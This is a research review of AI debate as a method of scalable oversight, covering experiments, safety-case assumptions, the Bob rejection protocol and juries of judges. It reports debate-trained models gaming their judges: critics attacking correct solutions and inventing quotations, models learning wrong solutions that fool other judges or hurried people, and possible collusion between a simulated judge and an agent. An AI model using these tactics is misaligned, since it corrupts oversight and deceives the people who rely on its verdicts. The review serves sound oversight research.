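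Bob was instructed to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he received no reward when the judge accepted Alice's answer. Bobs instructed to attack ended up behaving the same way.

Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, she gradually went back to solving the problems correctly and reached nearly her usual peak accuracy. This happened even without a critic, presumably because correct solutions were an easier way to win. The test was mild, since dishonesty learned in training may be harder to remove than dishonesty that comes from an instruction.

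Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept dishonest critiques because developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training. They think Bob should argue as strongly as possible against every solution, like a lawyer whose duty is to one side. This makes sense as long as right answers receive more reward than wrong ones. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so the model that developers deploy has also practised Bob's tactics. The experiments did not test whether this practice makes the model less honest in other work.

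In early runs, Bob won through sheer length, which made Alice's accuracy collapse. The word limit prevented this, but it could also stop him from explaining a subtle mistake.

Another experiment suggests that the judge was part of the difficulty. The researchers froze Alice and used the known answers to train Bob. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

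### A weaker judge

A judge who can solve a problem can guard against wrong solutions by working out an answer before reading anyone else's. In the experiment with school mathematics problems, this reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted from 72% to about 1%. The method is of little use on the problems debate was invented for, because the judge cannot solve them.

To imitate that situation, Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easier to hack than the standard one in every format. It stayed reliable longest with ABA, then AB, then A, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, she was nearly as accurate under this judge as she had been under the standard judge with only a critique. A rebuttal didn't help under the standard judge, probably because that judge was already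 reliable without one.

The arguments themselves got worse. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and in AB the judge was easily swayed. In ABA, Alice replied with accusations and capital letters of her own, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. This suggests that a reply can help a judge even when both debaters behave badly.

### When the critic hacks the judge

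In a smaller experiment from the same year, the critic succeeded where Bob mostly failed. Researchers trained Qwen3-30B, an openly available model, to propose and criticise solutions to competition mathematics problems. The main judge was a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer's accuracy rose during training and ended above that of a proposer trained without a critic and below that of one trained on the known answers.

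Meanwhile the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. These tactics also misled a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, but more slowly and less severely.

The solutions were able to improve while the judge got worse because training compared each solution with other attempts at the same problem, so only the difference in reward mattered. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and after the critic's attacks accepts only 20% and 5%. Most right solutions now lose, but they still win four times as often as wrong ones, so training still favours them. The signal is weaker, because the difference has shrunk from 50 percentage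 points to 15. If the critic won every debate, there would be no difference to learn from, which would explain the collapse that Kenton and colleagues saw when there were no word limits.

The two experiments therefore agree more than their headlines suggest. In both, solutions improved and the critic learned to make unfair objections. They differ in how much those objections damaged the judge, and several differences in design could explain this:

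| | Kenton and colleagues | Experiment with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Initially about as good at the problems as the model in training | Much weaker than the debaters in the main runs |
| Critic's length | At most 150 words | At most 768 tokens (word fragments), roughly 500 words or more |
| Problems | Hard for the model | Mostly within the model's ability |

The last row affects the critic's incentives. If 95% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can expect to win about 5% of debates. To win more, it has to attack correct work. On harder problems, an honest objection wins more often. Kenton and colleagues also emphasise this difference, and note that the other team had to limit its model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

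The four researchers blamed the rules of the debate, which always gave the critic more for a rejection and always gave it the last word. They suggested penalising objections that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at once. The last word can't be the whole explanation, because Bob also had it in the AB format. The experiment with Qwen3-30B ran each format only once, so it shows that this kind of failure can happen but not how often.

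### Whether the critic needs training

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict what training would do. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side used whichever of several attempts a weaker judge scored highest. Choosing attempts this way favours whatever persuades the judge, as training does, but doesn't change the model.

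On programming questions, picking the solutions the judge liked best made the results less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. Having the critic also pick its most persuasive attempts made no detectable difference, which suggests that an untrained critic may be enough.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where critics that did not learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. One possible reason is that selection can only find arguments a model already writes occasionally, and it works on each question separately. Training can turn a rare trick into a habit that the model applies everywhere, even if the trick only works against one particular critic. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation of selection. Its main results also cover only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

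### An earlier success with stories

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first clear evidence that training debaters could help a judge. The researchers trained a small Llama model to debate against itself about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had trained on human verdicts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues.

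During training, the debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. A consultant trained the same way also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story. The consultant quoted less, and by the end of training 98% of the quotations in its second speech were repeated from its first.

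GPT-4o, which had not been trained on human verdicts, served as a second judge. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that the debaters learned methods that are generally convincing, while the consultants partly learned the quirks of one judge.

Most of the gain came from the judge seeing both cases at once, not from refutation. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could answer the other, as after two-round debates. It was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read the cases of two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's arguments.

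These results look better than those in mathematics partly because the judge had an easier task. Debaters could win with verified quotations, which a critic of a mathematical proof cannot do. The training was also fairly light, and with more of it the debaters might have learned tricks that did not appear in this experiment. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers, so they could measure whether the judge chose better but not, as Kenton and colleagues did, whether the model learned to give better answers.

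### From AI judges to people

The judges in all these experiments were AI models, and some of the exploits would probably fail with people. A person is unlikely to mistake a sentence in Alice's solution for their own verdict. But people get tired and impatient, and Carro and colleagues found that people and AI judges can respond differently to the same debates. Debaters rewarded for winning should still have an incentive to find a human judge's weaknesses, though these may differ from an AI judge's.

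There is some evidence that tricks learned from a substitute for human judges also work on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on automatic scores meant to imitate human ratings, then asked people to check the models' answers within three to ten minutes. In one version of a reading task, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. Training also led people to approve more of the programs written by another model, although the programs were hardly more correct.

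A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this training. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the scoring model never saw the story. The model being trained had little chance of being right, so it could learn only to persuade. When the critics gave both models the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy in one version of the task rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that the general risk is real. The original results are poor evidence about ordinary training, but they still suggest that a model can learn from an automatic score how to fool hurried readers.

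In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used about 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, an AI persuader wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made openly available models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive to real people, but leading commercial models only 0.6 points more.

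Across the study, methods that made the AI more persuasive also made its claims less accurate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests in *How do AI models persuade?* that a model making more claims may run out of reliable facts, so the finding does not mean that false claims persuade better than true ones.

Neither study gave the persuader an opponent. To find out how much an opponent would help, researchers could train debaters on predicted human verdicts, then show people debates from several stages of training and check whether they judge more or less accurately as training proceeds. Arnesen and colleagues came close to this experiment, since their judge had learned from human verdicts, but they tested the trained debaters only on AI judges.

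## Errors that debaters can steer towards, and whether more judges help

Training that rewards winning will probably lead debaters to at least some of the judge's errors. A developer who wants to deploy a debate-trained system therefore has to argue that the remaining errors are rare enough to accept. Buhl and colleagues describe in their safety case what this argument would need. One of the safety case's main assumptions, which they call "good human input", is that human judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they actually receive.

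### Why the safety case depends on the judge

The safety case concerns an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, on a problem that would take people a week or two. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data centre. In the version that UK AISI published as a post, the developer has to defend four claims:

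1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play in debate.
2. An agent that plays this well makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after deployment, because the debates continue and the developer keeps training the agent on the verdicts.
4. With so few mistakes, the agent cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The judge matters most for the claim about mistakes. Since developers can't check the agent's answers against the truth, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, far too large to carry out, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge to decide every line of dispute. The developer has to show that a debate reaches nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. If judges are predictably wrong about some kind of claim, the procedure will be wrong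 about it too, and a debate that matches it perfectly will repeat the mistake.

An unreliable judge also undermines the claims about training and deployment. To show that training has worked, the developer needs evidence that the debaters have tried every strategy likely to earn a high reward and aren't holding any back. A thorough search for strategies produces better arguments, but if the judge is unreliable, it also finds the judge's weaknesses. After deployment, the same judges will keep missing whatever they missed in training.

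The developer checks each finished paper with several debates and uses it only if it passes them all. If a judge randomly misses a false claim 10% of the time, the claim passes three debates only 0.1% of the time. Repeating the debate does not help if the error is systematic.

"Good human input" can fall short in two ways: human judgements may differ from the truth, and the AI model that simulates them during training may differ from the real judgements. Researchers could measure how often people are right by running trial debates on mathematics questions with known answers, but people may do worse in other subjects. Where nobody knows the answers, researchers can only check whether the judgements look sensible and avoid known biases, so they would miss undiscovered ones. It is also unclear how small the systematic error has to be.

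The simulated judge could deliberately misreport what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the agent in training. Buhl and colleagues would address this with tests showing that the judge model is incapable of such deception. Such tests may be feasible because the simulated judge doesn't need superhuman abilities, but Buhl and colleagues leave open whether they would work for more capable judges.

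Debate may fail even if the judge answers every question correctly. A debater can switch between two meanings of a term, as with the iceberg in OpenAI's physics debates, and a judge who sees only the last sub-claim may not notice the switch.

To make the assumption more realistic, Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. They think moral and emotional biases matter less in AI research, but still expect cognitive biases and faulty reasoning. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the safety case, and they don't think current techniques could make the whole argument strong.

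### An oracle that is wrong on one question in a hundred

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* turns the assumption about judges into a mathematical one. It treats the human as an oracle:

H : X → ΔY

Here X is the set of possible questions, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. H gives a distribution because a person may answer the same question differently on different occasions. H is assumed to be wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, which describes how often each question comes up.

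This assumption limits how many questions people get wrong but doesn't specify which ones. It is meant for cases where nobody knows which questions those are. If a developer already knows that judges misunderstand conditional probabilities, other methods, such as training the judges, may deal with that.

Suppose ε = 1% and a debate depends on 20 answers from the judge. If the 20 questions are a random sample from μ, the chance that the judge gets them all right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. But a dishonest debater who can steer every question into the 1% that the judge gets wrong can make all 20 answers wrong without violating the assumption. If μ covers a million equally common questions, the assumption allows the judge to be wrong about 10,000 of them, and the debater needs only 20 of those.

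Steering doesn't have to be perfect to do damage:

| Share of the debate's questions that fall in the bad 1% | Chance that all 20 answers are right |
|---|---|
| 1% (no steering) | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% |

A low error rate on ordinary questions is therefore reassuring only if something also limits how much debaters can steer towards the judge's errors. If no question comes up in debates more than k times as often as it does under μ, the judge's error rate in debates is at most k × ε. With ε = 1%, this limit is 5% for k = 5 and 100% for k = 100.

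Developers can find out which questions the debaters raise by running the trained debaters. They could have experts check a sample of the judge's answers, though they would need to repeat this during training as the debaters' questions changed. They may know much less about the questions people normally meet, which makes k hard to estimate. A protocol could give no answer when the debaters' questions are too unlike the familiar ones. That would be safer, but of little use for new kinds of problem, where people most need help.

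### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

The post proposes a remedy called Bob rejection. Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false. Bob can overrule a limited number of the judge's answers:

1. Bob chooses a classifier R, a rule that marks certain questions for rejection.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of μ.
3. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.
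4. The judge's answers to all other questions stand.

If people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, Bob can mark exactly those questions. When a dishonest Alice steers the debate to one of them, Bob replaces the wrong answer with the right one, so she can't win by exploiting the judge's errors. Bob needs to know where the errors are, but the judge and the developer don't.

However, Bob wants to win even when Alice is right, and he can overrule correct answers too. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her claim has an argument that survives errors on any fraction ε of questions. Suppose μ covers 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule 100 answers. Alice makes a true claim, and every answer she relies on supports it:

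| What Alice's claim depends on | Answers Bob has to overturn | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers that must all support it | 1 | Bob |
| A majority of 99 answers | 50 | Bob |
| A majority of 999 answers | 500 | Alice |

Prover-estimator debate, which was designed to deal with obfuscated arguments, would accept the argument from 99 answers as fairly stable. Bob rejection is harsher because Bob's allowance covers the whole range of questions and he can use all of it on one argument. Bob rejection stops Alice from winning with false claims that rely on human error, but it also makes her lose with many true ones. For training, rejecting true claims is probably better than accepting false ones, but a protocol that rejects most true claims isn't much use.

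Bob can't write down his classifier, because it has to cover every question that could come up. The post gets around this with a version of cross-examination, in which a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, acts as the classifier:

1. The debate begins with a question, and the system saves Cliff.
2. The system shows Cliff random questions from μ, to check that he doesn't reject too many.
3. Alice and Bob debate, both knowing how Cliff would respond.
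4. When they reach a question for the judge, Cliff decides whether to reject it. If he does, Bob supplies the answer.

Cliff returns to his saved state after each question, so he can't adapt his policy to how the debate is going. Random checks would reveal if he rejected far too many questions. If he rejected 5% of them, the chance of no rejections in 100 questions would be only 0.6%.

The drawback is that Cliff must work out in advance how to treat questions that nobody has raised yet, which could be very hard. He might be able to build his policy gradually as the debate proceeds, but different branches of an argument can lead to the same questions, and the post doesn't offer a way to share the allowance between them.

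Real debaters also have limited computing power, so Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He can easily describe a bias that affects every question about conditional probabilities, but errors scattered among unrelated questions are hard to describe, and he might be unable to mark them all. Alice may also find such errors harder to steer towards, but the post gives no proof for debaters with limited computing power.

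### Choosing the error rate

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger teams that have more expertise and time. This requires knowing μ, which Irving admitted was hard. The comparison would also miss any errors that the larger teams share.

Irving's other suggestion was to set ε by usefulness, increasing Bob's allowance until the system stops making progress on a task, such as safety research, and then reducing it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest allowance that still allows progress, which may be smaller than the human error rate. If progress stops once Bob can overrule 0.5% of answers, but people are wrong on 1%, a dishonest Alice can still steer towards the remaining 0.5% of errors.

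Wei Dai also asked which arguments could survive Bob's objections, and offered an analogy that suggests very few could. The analogy replaces the human oracle with one that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs, so Bob can mark every one of them. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her answer without the oracle. Irving's reply addressed the choice of ε but not this objection.

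The same problem arises with human judges. If μ covers a million questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers, more than most debates would use. A developer could reduce that number by measuring ε only over questions related to the debate. If there were 2,000 of those, Bob could overrule only 20. But then the developer would have to assume that people are right about 99% of questions on every topic, including the topics that confuse them most. That is doubtful, even if 99% accuracy over a wide range of questions is believable.

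Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and some judges are better than others at particular tasks. Mistakes caused by tiredness may be close to random, while a manipulator can produce errors that all favour the same side. The ε model assumes the worst case, in which all errors favour the dishonest debater. This is cautious, but Bob's allowance must then cover even the harmless errors.

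### What a jury can correct

A developer could also ask several judges instead of adjusting one judge's answers. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and propose juries of varied judges to reduce the risk. Their argument is theoretical, but Carro and colleagues tested the idea. They relate their experiments to four questions that the argument leaves open: how to use the judges' confidence, how varied the jury should be, whether its members should talk to one another, and whether to mix people with AI models.

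A majority vote among several judges can be more accurate than a single judge. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7^3) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7^2 × 0.3), so the majority is right about 78% of the time. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. If each judge is right 40% of the time and their errors are independent, voting reduces accuracy to about 35%.

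| Judges | One judge | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 70% of the time, independent errors | 70% | 78% | 87% |
| Each right 70% of the time, identical errors | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each right 40% of the time, independent errors | 40% | 35% | 29% |

This is the reasoning behind Condorcet's jury theorem, the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. As a jury of independent members grows, its accuracy approaches 100% if each member is right more than half the time, and 0% if each is right less than half the time.

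A jury can be more accurate on average than a single judge, yet make it easier for a dishonest debater to win by steering the debate towards questions that judges usually get wrong. Suppose each judge is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of questions and 20% of the time on the rest. A single judge is then right 87.5% of the time overall, and a majority vote of three independent judges is right about 90.4% of the time. But on the difficult tenth, the jury is right only 10.4% of the time, so a dishonest debater who steers every debate there wins about 90% of the time with the jury, compared with 80% with a single judge.

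A jury does help when its members have different weak spots. Suppose each of three judges is always wrong on 1% of questions and right on the others, and the judges' weak spots are independent. At least two of the judges are then wrong on only about 0.03% of questions. Out of a million questions, the debater has about 300 to aim for instead of 10,000. This makes steering much harder but doesn't rule it out, because 300 is still more than the 20 questions needed in the earlier example.

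In training, a developer gets some of this benefit just by assigning each debate to a different person. If an argument fools 30% of people, it wins 30% of its debates before randomly chosen judges, so on average it earns less reward than an honest reply. A jury of three cuts its share of wins to 22%, which gives training a clearer signal. But if the argument fools 60% of people, it already wins most of its debates, and a jury of three raises its share to 65%, because majority voting strengthens the existing signal even when that signal favors the wrong argument.

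Judges on real panels share some errors but not others. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested a panel of three AI judges on factual claims, some with conflicting evidence. In 27 cases of conflicting evidence, the panel wrongly declared the claim either supported or refuted. All three judges made the same mistake in 14 of these cases. In the other 13, two judges outvoted a third that had noticed the conflict.

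Giving a single dissenter more power prevented many of these mistakes. When the panel could take a side only if no judge reported a conflict, it wrongly did so on about 5% of the conflicting claims. However, its accuracy on clearly supported or refuted claims was only 67%, compared with 78% for direct judging. A designer of debates could similarly reward a debater only when the jury is unanimous, though this would not protect against errors that all the judges share. If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, they agree in 37% of cases and are right in 93% of those.

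More elaborate ways of combining votes have the same limit. *RoPoLL* (2026) studies how to combine scores from AI judges when some are unreliable in arbitrary ways. If a majority of the judges are unreliable, they can make any answer look right, and no method of combining the scores can recover the truth without further information about the judges.

Juries also take more human attention. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased judgement and limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A jury of three needs three people to read every debate, and the same effort could cover three times as many debates with one judge each. If the errors are random, training averages them out anyway, so the extra debates may be more useful than the jury.

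### Groups of people

Research on groups gave some reason to expect that discussion among judges would help. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, cites earlier work in which discussion greatly improved a group's accuracy. It lists as an open question whether pooling several people's answers, weighting them by confidence, or letting people talk before they decide would improve the training signal.

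Carro and colleagues tested all three with the same debates about science and technology they showed to single judges. After reading a debate and answering individually, some participants discussed it with one to three others for 3 to 10 minutes, then gave a final answer. A neutral coordinator opened and closed each discussion.

Other participants discussed the debate with two AI models, each assigned to defend one of the answers. The researchers used the answers people gave individually, before any discussion, to calculate how groups would have voted. In a confidence-weighted vote, a judge who is 80% confident counts twice as much as one who is 40% confident.

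| Method | Accuracy before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Individuals who talked to other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who talked to two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains in the two voting rows were statistically significant. Majority-vote accuracy rose by more than 19 percentage points, mostly because the judges had read the debate. The individual answers that went into the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debates and 61% afterwards. As expected from the arithmetic of majority voting, the groups were slightly less accurate than their members before the debates, when most individual answers were wrong, and slightly more accurate afterwards, when most were right. The majority vote's final accuracy was only one or two percentage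 points higher than that of the individuals.

Three judges who are each right 61% of the time would reach the right majority verdict about 66% or 67% of the time if their errors were independent. The actual majorities were right 62.5% of the time, which may mean that people who read the same debate tended to make the same mistakes, though there were too few groups to be sure.

The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is also weak. If there were 72 groups, which fits the published percentages, the weighted vote was right in two more groups than the ordinary vote, both before and after the debate. Weighting could also backfire if debaters learned to exploit it, because one judge who is wrong and 95% confident would outvote two who are right but only 45% confident each.

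Discussion with other people changed accuracy by less than a point. These participants had all read the debate and seldom had expert knowledge, so they may have had little to tell each other. A longer discussion, or one between people with different skills, might have a larger effect. In the discussions with AI models, the models defended opposing answers, so the exchange was more like another short debate than a discussion among jurors, and the participant was still the only human judge.

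### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of three or seven AI judges and instructed each judge to hold either a true or a false general belief. In some panels, judges with the true belief had a majority of one, and in others, judges with the false belief did. Every debate went to both kinds of panel. Some panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In others, the judges were drawn from five models from three companies and had different demographic profiles.

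This design makes it hard for voting to succeed, because if every judge keeps its assigned belief and votes accordingly, the panel is right in exactly half the cases, whatever its size. After debate, majority votes by three copies of Claude were right 53.8% of the time, and votes by seven copies 56.3%. Neither the change from before the debate nor the difference between panel sizes was significant. The result illustrates what happens when most of a jury shares a mistaken belief, but it is weak evidence of how a panel of AI judges without assigned beliefs would do.

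The effect of discussion depended on the panel:

| Panel | Accuracy before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude, required to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven varied judges | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The fall in the first row and the rise in the last were statistically significant. Requiring agreement did the most harm to the panels that should have done best, those in which two of the three copies had the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

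Conformity explains much of this. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the judges had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. If judges in the minority just join the majority, discussion doesn't change the panel's verdict, because the majority would have won the vote anyway.

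Conformity alone would affect right and wrong minorities equally, but among the copies of Claude it did not. Varied panels showed the opposite pattern:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

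Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may have been more persuasive among the copies, which would count against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A less worrying explanation they give is that Claude may have followed the instruction to hold a false belief more firmly than the instruction to hold a true one. Because the beliefs were assigned, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

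The study also doesn't show what made the varied panels better. Their members differed in both underlying model and demographic profile, and either difference could have helped. Some of the models may also have been better at abandoning a false belief, as Gemini 2.5 Pro was when judging alone. The researchers didn't test voting by varied panels, so it is unknown whether variety would help without discussion.

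### Debaters who learn to fool a panel

Voudouris, Witte and Akata emphasise the worst claims a debater could steer a jury towards. Carro and colleagues could not test these claims because their debaters defended fixed statements.

In the school mathematics experiment, a model learned to write wrong solutions that an AI judge approved. These solutions also fooled judges from other model families, which the model had not trained against, and a strict panel of three judges still accepted 55% of them. The experiment had no opposing debater to point out the mistakes, and people might not share the AI judges' weaknesses. But tricks learned against one judge can evidently work on others, so judges from different companies may share more weaknesses than their variety suggests.
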